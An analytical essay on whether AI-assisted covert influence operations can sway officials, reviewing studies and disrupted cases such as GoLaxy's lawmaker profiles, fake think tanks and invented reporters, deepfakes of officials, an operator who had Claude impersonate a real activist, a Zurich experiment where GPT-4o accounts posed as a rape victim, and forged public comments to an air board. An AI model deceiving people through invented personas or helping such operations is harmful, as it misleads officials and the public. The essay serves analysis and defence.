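People have been able to make convincing fake pictures with Photoshop for decades. Many propagandists don't bother, because a real photograph with a false caption is enough if it supports what readers already think. Better fakes would also have to outweigh any improvement in reliable content. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to do harm overall.

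Misleading content is rare, so a small gain in the persuasiveness of reliable content can offset a much larger gain for false content. Suppose 98 of every 100 news items someone reads are reliable and 2 are false. If AI makes the reliable items 1% more convincing, it would have to make the false ones 49% more convincing to cancel out the benefit. But this calculation treats every item as equally important. For an aide about to brief a legislator, one forged report on the bill could matter more than a hundred accurate articles about something else.

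AI can write a different message for every voter, but somebody still has to pay to show it to them, and political advertising has little effect even on those who see it. One campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, with minimal impact. Newer research also gives little reason to fear tailored messages. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes a study in which highly customised messages worked no better than a single basic argument.

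The best reply is that a covert operator may know much more about an official than an advertiser knows about a voter. Knowing that a legislator is worried about a particular factory is more useful than knowing her age and party.

### How the argument has changed since 2023

In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned only in a footnote that chatbots might pose as people on social media, form relationships with users and then feed them misinformation, a possibility they called "entirely speculative". Barnes described a similar danger in *Risks from AI persuasion*, comparing the influence of a companion chatbot to that of a charismatic partner.

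Simon and Altay, two of the three authors, have since answered Barnes's comparison in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They cite research finding that people mostly choose partners who already share their politics. Couples' views converge only a little afterwards, and there is little sign that argument is the cause. If partners rarely change each other's politics, a chatbot probably won't either. This is a good objection as far as voting is concerned, but it is weaker for technical questions. An aide can support the same party all her life and still believe a friend about what a clause in a tax bill would do.

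Meta reported that AI produced less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers examined on its platforms during the 2024 elections, although many people had predicted a flood of AI fakes. Simon and Altay, writing after those elections, conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, reply that this success "should not be mistaken for stability", because the technology and its uses keep changing.

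By 2026 the sceptics had conceded some points. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots can change minds and says he would have doubted it five years ago. He now thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, against $100 for traditional campaigning. A saving of between a quarter and about a half is useful to a campaign, but it is far smaller than the fall in the cost of producing text.

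Simon and Altay also suggested that truth might have an advantage, because chatbots seem to persuade mainly by giving facts. In one experiment, a chatbot talked people out of false conspiracy theories but did not weaken their belief in a real conspiracy, the CIA's MK Ultra programme. That suggestion now looks doubtful because of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team that includes some of the researchers behind the earlier experiment.

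Other sceptics point out that there is little sign of AI persuasion outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, the results should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives this apparent lack of impact more weight than the experiments, and guesses that AI is generally more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional. The lack of visible results is decent evidence against large effects on voters, but much weaker evidence about officials, because an operation that won over one adviser might leave no public trace.

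In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) also expect fears to exceed reality, but they think AI will help less capable groups monitor people and produce material. This fits a limited version of the covert lobbying argument, in which AI mostly helps operators with little money.

### Why officials may be harder to fool

Most of this research is about the public, so the case that officials are harder targets rests more on reasoning than on experiments. A legislator who has spent ten years on a tax committee has heard many companies threaten to close factories. On a contested bill, lobbyists for the other side will want to point out false claims, and staff can check who a stranger is before passing on his message.

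Officials can also allow for a speaker's interests. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a bill would close a factory. A lobbyist for the company would predict the closure 90% of the time if it were coming and 60% of the time if it weren't, so his warning should raise her estimate only to about 27%. Suppose an independent researcher would also predict it 90% of the time if it were coming, but only 10% of the time if it weren't. The same warning from the researcher should raise her estimate to about 69%.

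This also explains why an operator would want to pose as the researcher. Officials can only discount interests they know about, so discounting protects them much better from open lobbying than from covert manipulation.

Some sceptics compare a persuasive AI to a technical adviser. Politicians have long relied on advisers who know more than they do and who may exaggerate threats in their own field or favour one party. Politicians trust some of these advisers too much and others too little, but this has not destroyed democracies. On this view, officials would listen to an AI without simply obeying it, unless events became so hard to follow that they had to defer to it.

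The usual reply is that a human adviser can reach only a few decision-makers, while an AI system could advise many at once, choose what they read and earn their trust by being right about most things. That worry is reasonable for software that officials choose to use, but it applies less to an unknown correspondent with a false name, who starts without their trust.

AI fakes can fool experts too. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) report in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared a fake AI video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv. But he was posting online, not making policy, and presumably had no aides to check the video first, so the case isn't evidence that such fakes can fool well-staffed offices.

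The protection is also uneven. A well-known bill in Congress attracts advocates on every side, but an amendment to a state licensing rule may attract only one. If that advocate is a fake persona, there may be nobody to contradict it. The aides who are supposed to catch false claims may also be the operator's main targets.

### Forged letters, edited photographs and spam

Simon and Altay expect societies to get used to AI fakes as they did to earlier ones. People once feared that radio would allow mass manipulation of opinion and that Photoshop would make it impossible to tell real pictures from fake ones, but they learned to pay more attention to where a picture came from. A poor phone video shared by the BBC has more impact than a sharp one from a stranger because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the stranger's video but can hardly make viewers trust the stranger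 more.

Letters and email fit the same pattern. Someone who couldn't judge a letter by its contents could look for a seal or a familiar signature, or ask the supposed sender. Email providers now check a message's contents and which server sent it.

Much of the delay came from building systems that could verify a source. Spam was a common nuisance by the late 1990s, but Gmail and Yahoo only began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail in 2024. Engineers had to agree on standards and large providers had to enforce them, and even now filters block some legitimate mail.

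Checking the news also takes continuing effort. Simon, Altay and Mercier say misinformation is rare in rich democracies thanks to the hard work of journalists, fact-checkers and experts. Open Forum's *How AI rots our information* describes how AI summaries take readers and income from the news organisations that do much of this work. If that continues, people could lose trusted sources just as they come to depend on them more.

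The analogy is weakest when an operator can also fabricate the source. The Emirati operator, for example, published reports under the identity of a real Swiss organisation. In another case that Linch discusses, researchers from Zurich secretly tested GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Its accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, so readers who gave weight to the speaker's experience were trusting something the model had made up. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for persuasiveness.

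An official can still phone the BBC or a ministry on a number she already has, so trusting the source works fairly well for established organisations. It works badly for a new think tank, a small foreign charity or an ordinary constituent, who may have no reputation to check.

People may also be worse at discounting a doubtful source than the argument assumes. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such labels on 1,601 people in the United States. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a misleading article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. However, knowing that an AI wrote something is different from knowing that the sender is dishonest,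 and neither paper shows that people would trust a stranger as much as the BBC.

Defenders can also use AI, for instance to warn people about election rumours in advance. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*. Those who are alarmed reply that checking a claim still tends to take more work than inventing one.

### How alarm can do harm

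Warnings about fakes could make things worse if people are already too suspicious. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but tend to be too sceptical of true news. In the two experiments with the misleading article, warning readers beforehand lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas correcting the false claims afterwards did. The experiments only partly support the sceptics, because distrusting AI text is not the same as distrusting accurate news.

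Simon and Altay worry most about elections. If voters keep hearing that AI can swing an election, some may reject a close result even when nobody interfered. In a survey on the 2024 US presidential election, four in five people were at least somewhat worried about AI's role in election misinformation, and those who followed more news about AI were more worried. This doesn't show that the news caused the worry, since people who were already worried may follow more news about AI.

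Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* warns that rules driven by fear of AI could limit free expression. Simon and Altay add that a focus on AI can distract from older threats, such as the intimidation of election officials.

The sceptics' position is somewhat inconsistent, because if people are so hard to persuade, alarming headlines shouldn't change their minds much either. Simon and Altay accept this, and expect such headlines to reduce trust only a little compared with other causes. They also concede that past warnings may have helped prevent harm, and that overreacting may do less harm in the long run than underreacting. Those who are alarmed can add that keeping quiet is also risky, since an aide who has never heard of fake constituents has little reason to check for them.

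## Operations aimed at officials and the people they trust

To change a decision through someone an official trusts, a covert operator has to find that person, write something she will read, get it to her, and convince her enough to pass it on. In the cases that came to light between 2024 and October 2026, operators often used AI to find people and write to them. Fewer of these cases show that a message reached its target, and none shows that a message led an adviser or lobbyist to change an official's decision.

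Much of the evidence comes from the companies that run the chatbots, which usually can't see whether a customer sent the result to anyone.

### Files on lawmakers and UN investigators

In April 2025 a colleague sent a link to 399 leaked pages in Mandarin to Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon technology official now at Vanderbilt University. The pages came from GoLaxy, a Beijing company set up in 2010 by an institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* reports that the Vanderbilt researchers found profiles of at least 117 sitting US lawmakers, more than a fifth of Congress, and of more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. GoLaxy also appeared to be tracking journalists and thousands of right-wing influencers. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes the 117 lawmakers as Republicans,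 but Defense One doesn't give their party.

The researchers say GoLaxy collects millions of pieces of data from social media, builds psychological profiles from them, and uses the Chinese language model DeepSeek to run personas tailored to individual targets. This is close to the system Schneier and Sanders worried about, but it uses invented acquaintances instead of donations. It also takes a large staff; GoLaxy had nearly 1,000 employees.

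A profile doesn't show that anyone contacted the lawmaker. The researchers say GoLaxy has run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The Cipher Brief's *Lawmakers ‘Bullseye and Bait’ in AI-Driven Deepfake Campaigns*, an opinion article, adds that GoLaxy allegedly profiled opposition figures in both places and aimed tailored messages at them on X. The Record says only that the personas were "possibly" at work in the United States. None of these accounts describes a message to a member of Congress or an aide.

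GoLaxy told the New York Times that its products rely mainly on open-source data and that it does not specially collect data on US officials. The first claim may well be true, because lawmakers publish a great deal about themselves, but the second is hard to reconcile with files on 117 of them. Soon after the newspaper asked for comment, pages about the company's government work began to disappear from its website. That suggests GoLaxy wanted to hide who its customers were, but it is little evidence of whether the product works. A company that sells persuasion also has a reason to exaggerate in its presentations. Defense One quotes Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that it was unclear whether AI increases the impact of influence operations.

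Operators may also want files on people they have no hope of persuading. The Emirati operator who profiled 18 members of the European Parliament also used Claude to compile dossiers on UN special rapporteurs, independent human rights experts who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. Anthropic calls the files "counter-accountability dossiers", which suggests the aim was to discredit the rapporteurs or prepare answers to their criticism. The operator's instructions named senior Emirati officials as the intended readers of the work.

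The same operator used Claude to write testimony for the UN Human Rights Council, and borrowed the name of a real Sudanese human-rights organisation so that the testimony would seem to come from independent local witnesses. This was a well-designed attempt to reach decision-makers through people they might believe. Anthropic doesn't know whether the intended speakers ever received the text.

### Approaches by email and chat

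Some operators have gone beyond profiling and drafted messages to officials. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a few ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose users wrote to state-level US officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. The emails came from "Nimbus Hub Consulting", supposedly a Hong Kong firm. The senders praised the recipient's government experience, offered well-paid but vaguely described consulting work, and tried to move the conversation to a video call.

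ChatGPT wrote the emails in English and tailored each one to its recipient. In one case, the user uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile. People chose the recipients and decided what to offer, and someone would presumably have had to appear on the calls. One user, a self-described novice, asked for help installing software that swaps faces on live video.

OpenAI thought the emails resembled foreign intelligence services' attempts to recruit sources. If the emails were meant to recruit sources, the operators may have wanted information more than influence, although an analyst who comes to depend on a client might start to see things the client's way. OpenAI could not tell whether the users had sent the emails, and found no evidence that anyone replied.

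In an earlier case, the operators focused on a more specific decision. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes Chinese-speaking users who polished and translated correspondence to a US senator about the nomination of an administration official. Senators vote on such nominations. Again, OpenAI could not confirm that the users sent anything.

The same users posed as journalists and as a consultancy in Turkey called Visionary Advisory Group. They translated an offer of $2,000 an hour for interviews about US economic policy and offers to pay for classified documents. ChatGPT could correct the operators' letters, but the consultancy's English website still had Chinese characters in its menu where "contact us" should have been, a clue that a careful aide might notice.

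A model's refusal may not stop an operator who has other tools. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included emailing complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching posts online, most with no engagement, but did not establish whether any politician received the emails.

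A China-aligned operator got replies when he used Claude to approach people in Syria in the local dialect for information about Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude sorted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and helped to profile people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator then wrote to people who seemed to have access to the units and offered to pay them for reports. Anthropic suspects that he meant to pass the results to a human case officer, and considers it likely, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

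This is decent evidence that AI let one person who knew no Arabic hold a conversation he couldn't have held before. It is weaker evidence about legislative aides. An aide in Washington can usually find an English-speaking policy analyst to talk to, and a stranger who offers her money for information is likely to alarm her.

### Messages from familiar people

An operator who takes over an existing relationship doesn't have to earn anyone's trust. Anthropic describes an operation it links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and its political front. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it that it was now that person, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were writing to an AI-assisted account.

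The operation also collected material from more than 500 social media channels and used nearly 52,000 archived messages from the conversations to build psychological files on dozens of people in Iran. The impersonation accounts sent one fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. People still supervised the operation closely, and a committee approved material. At least four of those involved worked for the political front's official media.

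This case comes closest to Barnes's picture of influence through a friend. The messages arrived and the contacts answered, which no one has shown for the emails to American officials. However, Anthropic doesn't report whether any of the contacts changed their minds or acted differently, and they were an activist's acquaintances, not a legislator's advisers. The activist had also built their trust himself, without Claude, whereas a new persona writing to an aide would start without any.

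Impersonators have also reached senior officials directly with deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice. In 2025, someone used fake audio of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. The Cipher Brief says the recordings deceived at least five government officials and three foreign ministers, but other accounts say only that the impersonator contacted the targets. The weaker claim is safer, because a minister can receive a voice message without believing it. The Cipher Brief also doesn't describe anything a recipient did as a result.

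A year earlier, Senator Ben Cardin took a call from a deepfake of Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister. The caller tried to get him to reveal sensitive information about Ukrainian weapons, though The Cipher Brief doesn't report that he revealed any. There is good evidence that the fake reached Cardin, but the evidence about who was behind it is tentative. People briefed on the FBI's investigation suspected that the Russian government might be responsible and that the caller wanted remarks he could use as propaganda.

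These two cases show that AI can help a stranger get an official's attention, which sceptics consider the hard part. But a suspicious official can telephone Rubio's or Kuleba's colleagues, and each further conversation gives her another chance to check. A deepfake therefore seems better suited to extracting one remark or one document than to advising an official for months.

Operators can also impersonate officials without AI. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement described operators who had disguised themselves as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that the dissident's public statements were illegal. OpenAI could not verify everything the user claimed.

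### Invented experts and reporters

False fronts reach officials more slowly, through what they and their staff read. OpenAI exposed four notable ones in 2026. Its February report described an invented academic, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a Russian-promoted think tank. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published that October, described two more operations, "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". All four mixed invented people with real ones or real outlets. The last column gives OpenAI's rating on the six-category Breakout Scale.

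| Front | What was fake | What was real | Main use of ChatGPT | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dr Manuel Godsin", promoted from Russia | Apparently the man and his doctorate | The African news sites that published him | Writing articles and social media posts | Low Four |
| International Burke Institute, promoted from Russia | Some experts' membership and many bylines | The experts, and articles copied from elsewhere | Writing social media posts about the institute | Low Three |
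| Social Research Center ("Dark Clark"), run from Russia | "Mia Clark", who hired the staff | The researchers and much of their work | Writing reports to the operators' superiors | Five |
| Seven reporters ("Bogus Bylines"), run from Iran | The reporters | About a dozen outlets | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors | Four for the articles |

An invented expert first needs somewhere to publish. Small news sites often welcome free articles, and an editor who likes a piece may not check who wrote it. Each article makes the next one easier to place, because editors can look up the author's record. Once other sites have republished his work, an aide who searches for the topic may find it and cite the outlet without thinking much about the author.

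Godsin had published 53 articles. One, in South Africa's *Sunday Independent*, said he held a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched the university's library and Norway's national research archive and found no trace of him. The photograph used with his name matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile. These checks take a few minutes, but several editors apparently didn't make them. His articles accused a German arms company of getting around export controls through a South African subsidiary, a claim that might interest a legislator's office.

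The International Burke Institute borrowed real people's reputations, listing well-known scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky on its website. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One study of migration appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site listed at least three current and former experts from her think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute.

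Copying is effective because a reader who judged the site by the quality of its research would often have been reading good research. The institute could then offer that reader its own "sovereignty index", which favored Russia over Western countries. An index suits policy readers because they can quote a country's score without reading the method behind it.

The institute answered with an unsigned statement disputing *Le Monde*'s coverage of the findings. According to Brandt, the statement did not address UNICEF's denial of the partnership claimed on the institute's website. Real people in Israel may have represented the institute in article submissions and at conferences. OpenAI could not work out how they were connected to the operators in Russia, so it would be unfair to assume that everyone involved knew about the operators.

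Brandt, who used to run the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, thinks the case shows AI accelerating such operations by making targeted content easier to produce and harder to trace. But OpenAI found that its models had not written the institute's articles or country reports, and that ChatGPT had mostly supplied promotional posts. The operators may have used other AI tools, and Brandt mentions AI-generated personas and videos. But they didn't need a language model to copy 34 articles, and AI seems to have contributed more to the institute's publicity than to its apparent expertise. Meta found that the operators had also tried to place fake papers by invented authors on real academic sites, which could have given the institute a research record of its own.

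During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, Iranian operators attributed false claims to the American think tanks CSIS, Brookings and RAND, according to Anthropic. This is easier than creating an institute, but readers can check the attributions on the real think tanks' websites.

"Dark Clark" is the only operation that OpenAI has rated Category Five. Its operators ran a research centre that supposedly studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and used the name Mia Clark to hire local researchers and pay their salaries. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, says the centre published more than 60 articles, many containing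 original research.

A real researcher is a better front than an invented one because she can meet people, answer detailed questions and honestly deny working for Moscow. The operators gained these advantages by paying wages, so little of the benefit came from AI.

The high rating came from a different part of the operation. The operators reported that in May 2026 they used a fake email address to pose as the education authority in Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Some schools supposedly complied and sent back photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that after one Polish article, a far-right Polish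 member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from the country.

This is the clearest example in these cases of an elected politician responding to fabricated events. But he made a suggestion rather than a decision, and as a far-right Polish politician, he may already have held much the same view of Bandera's admirers. The crucial step was an ordinary forged email to schools. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to describe their work to their bosses, though they also used it to write some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

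The operators' reports to their bosses are also unreliable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The Lima story is better supported than most of their claims because OpenAI found matching press coverage, and NPR points to a Peruvian outlet that reported one of the school events. The number of schools that took part comes only from the operators.

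AI played a larger role in "Bogus Bylines", in which operators in Iran used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States and to write to editors as seven invented reporters. They placed almost 100 articles, including at least 21 in the UK-based Middle East Monitor. One outlet had nearly two million followers on Facebook, according to Antoniuk. The outlets varied in how much they checked. Daily Kos, a progressive American site, told NPR that its fake author had posted in a community section that staff do not review before publication.

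The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the seven reporters together published six or seven a month. A couple of competent writers could have produced that many without AI. The operators seem instead to have lacked convincing English. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago.

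Editors are also intermediaries, and some published articles attributed to people who did not exist. In that sense, "Bogus Bylines" is a documented case of AI helping to deceive people whom policy readers rely on. It doesn't show that any official read the articles or acted on them. OpenAI couldn't identify the operator, but thought the pattern fitted a firm working for hire.

### Hired firms in domestic politics

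Hired firms also work for domestic clients. In spring 2026 Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors the AI industry, wrote about a news site allegedly staffed by AI "journalists" that attacked the industry's critics. According to Obsolete, a publication very critical of the industry's lobbying, Johnston found that Build American AI, an advocacy group, was paying the contractor behind the "journalists". Build American AI is the sister organisation of Leading the Future, a super PAC that spends heavily against candidates who favour regulating AI.

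Leading the Future replied that it did not use the platform and had not known of it until it saw the article. It said an outside vendor seemed to have used it without the group's knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. Nothing published so far settles whether anyone at either group ordered the attacks.

The argument over responsibility extends to OpenAI because its president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI says he acted in a personal capacity and that it has no affiliation with either group and has given them no funding or other support. Obsolete reports that Build American AI's executive director called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist, but OpenAI denied this too.

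If the allegations are right, the site hid its sponsor and invented its reporters, so it fails two of the tests that separate lobbying from manipulation. There is no evidence that it influenced a legislator. Officials can also get confused about sponsors without any fake reporters. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, says congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants.

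Anthropic found that an Istanbul technology company that sold online manipulation was using Claude to build a platform with about a thousand fake accounts, a fake news site and fabricated dossiers on an opposition politician. The company presented the platform as a defence against disinformation and sought a contract with Malaysia's national communications regulator. Anthropic found no evidence that it got the contract, which would have let it advise officials on online manipulation while carrying it out, and given it access that no fake persona could match.

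### What would show a changed decision

None of these cases shows AI manipulating a lobbyist or adviser into changing an official's decision. The Polish politician's remark comes closest to showing an effect on an official, but it was only a suggestion. The letters to the US senator come closest to involving a specific decision, though nobody knows whether the operators sent them.

Proof would probably require records from several sources. An AI company's logs could show that an operator used its model to write a particular claim. The adviser's messages could show that she received and believed it, and a dated briefing could show that she passed it on. An invented detail would make the claim much easier to trace. If a persona made up a figure of 412 lost jobs and that figure then appeared in a legislator's briefing, investigators could be fairly confident where it came from.

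They would still have to show that the briefing mattered. An official might have voted the same way because of her party, her donors or an honest lobbyist who made the same argument. The best evidence would be a decision she had drafted before the contact and changed soon afterwards, giving the false claim as her reason. The evidence would be stronger still if she reversed the decision when she learned the truth, or if similar colleagues who never heard the claim had decided differently.

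Few successful operations would leave a trail complete enough to prove them, so the lack of a proven case is only modest evidence that none has succeeded. If one successful manipulation in ten becomes public within a couple of years, the chance that none of five would have surfaced is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 20 successes it would be about 12%, and with 50 about 0.5%. On that assumption, the lack of public cases would be strong evidence against dozens of successes but very weak evidence against a handful. If only one in 50 becomes public, there would be a 36% chance that none had surfaced even after 50 successes.

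## Fabricated public comments and AI tools in official offices

A covert operator can get a message into an official's office without the help of a friendly adviser. He can write to the office posing as hundreds of ordinary constituents, or publish false material where the office's AI tools are likely to find it.

### Machine-written letters to state legislators

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would treat machine-written letters like human ones. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on those letters and had it write new ones. A program then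 sent 32,398 emails to about 7,100 state legislators. According to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*, the average legislator received equal numbers of human and machine-written letters.

Their offices replied to 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the GPT-3 letters. With roughly 16,000 letters of each kind, the GPT-3 letters got about 300 fewer replies. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but it hardly matters to an operator who can send letters almost for free.

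The gap varied by issue. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. They were slightly higher for GPT-3 on education, though that difference could easily be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, GPT-3's reply rate was about four percentage points lower. Some of its letters had obvious mistakes. In one, "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father, and at least one legislator noticed. Current models rarely make such mistakes, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

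Kreps and Kriner counted replies because a busy legislator would presumably ignore a message that looked robotic. A reply is a reasonable sign that an office found a letter credible, but a weak sign that the letter influenced anyone. An aide may send the same thank-you to everybody who writes, and a legislator can answer a letter warmly and still vote the other way. An office can also add a letter to its tally of opinion without replying, so a letter may have some influence that the experiment would miss.

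The comparison is also limited because students wrote the human letters for the experiment, so both kinds of constituent were invented. It doesn't show how either kind would fare against a real resident who mentions her children's school and phones the office a week later. Kreps and Kriner suggest that staff look for details about the district, which the machine's letters tended to lack. Four or five letters on different subjects also can't show how an office would respond to an organised campaign that sent thousands on one bill. That volume could make the office take notice or make it suspicious.

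Kreps and Kriner also expected officials to start discounting genuine letters. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich set out to study such indirect effects, including what happens when people know AI may have written a letter.

### Twenty thousand emails and a 7–5 vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which oversees air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California, received a flood of public comments on proposed rules to encourage a switch from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The district spent nearly two years on the rules, which would have put a fee on new gas appliances and set rising sales targets for electric ones, reaching 90% by 2036. It estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

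Before the board voted, public affairs consultant Matt Klink hired CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database, and that the campaign sent the district more than 20,000 messages opposing the rules. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

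Staff found some of the emails odd. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several came from the same CiviClick address but seemed to be from different people. Another thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the people named on the comments to ask whether they had sent them, and only five answered. Two said they had, and three knew nothing about the messages.

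Three of the five people who answered denied sending a comment, but five answers are too small a sample to judge the other 20,000 comments. Of the 172 comments checked, the number of false ones could range from 3 (about 2%), if everyone who didn't answer had really sent a comment, to 170 (about 99%), if none of them had. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules by seven votes to five and sent them back to a committee. Two changed votes would have reversed the result. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference", but he was promoting a campaign he had run. Neither account identifies a board member who changed their vote because of the emails.

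### The campaign's defence and the other pressures

Klink says the campaign told residents about costs that the district had explained badly, and made it easy for them to object. If the people named on the emails agreed to send them, this was ordinary organised lobbying, but any message that used someone's name without consent was covert manipulation, whoever paid for it. Klink did not answer questions about who had paid. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, which owns the Southern California Gas Company, a public opponent of the rules. Sempra therefore had an interest in the result, but that doesn't show that it paid for the emails.

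Klink's best argument is that the emails were only one part of a larger effort. Almost 40 local governments, almost 100 business and community groups and a Democratic candidate for governor opposed the rules. The gas company and its allies had encouraged mayors to write, testify and pass resolutions, though Takemura reports that they also spread misleading information about the rules. A board made up partly of local politicians might well care more about a mayor's letter than about a thousand emails.

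In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in the area, also warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A federal appeals court had already struck down a ban on gas in new buildings in Berkeley. About 250 people joined the board's meeting in person or online, and many of the opponents among them were worried about the cost of upgrading their homes.

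Any of these could explain a narrow defeat. It is also hard to separate the effect of the forged emails from that of the real ones. If 60% were forged, in line with the five replies, the board would still have received about 8,000 genuine objections, far more than it was used to, so the forgeries might have made little difference. A careful board member would not have inferred much from even 20,000 genuine objections, since they would have come from about one resident in 850 and the campaign chose whom to contact.

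Nobody outside the campaign knows what part AI played. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI for this client but confirms that it offers AI tools to personalise messages. A campaigner at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly sceptical of the denial. Sending messages in other people's names doesn't require a language model, as the fake net neutrality comments of 2017 showed.

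State lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura wrote in March 2026 that no formal investigation had begun. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that by June the district had not definitively concluded that AI wrote the comments and was considering whether to require proof that each commenter is human. Such a requirement would stop some automated comments, but it wouldn't show whether the person agreed with the message.

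### The Bay Area and North Carolina

The evidence of forgery is better in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the Common Sense Coalition, an industry association, used the Speak4 platform to email members of the regional air board. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities*, a Sierra Club press release, says a watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten, or 12%, went out without the consent of the people named on them. The emails asked for studies of the economic impact of the board's rules, which the law already requires. Speak4 advertises AI features, but it isn't clear whether AI wrote these emails, and there is no sign yet that they changed a rule.

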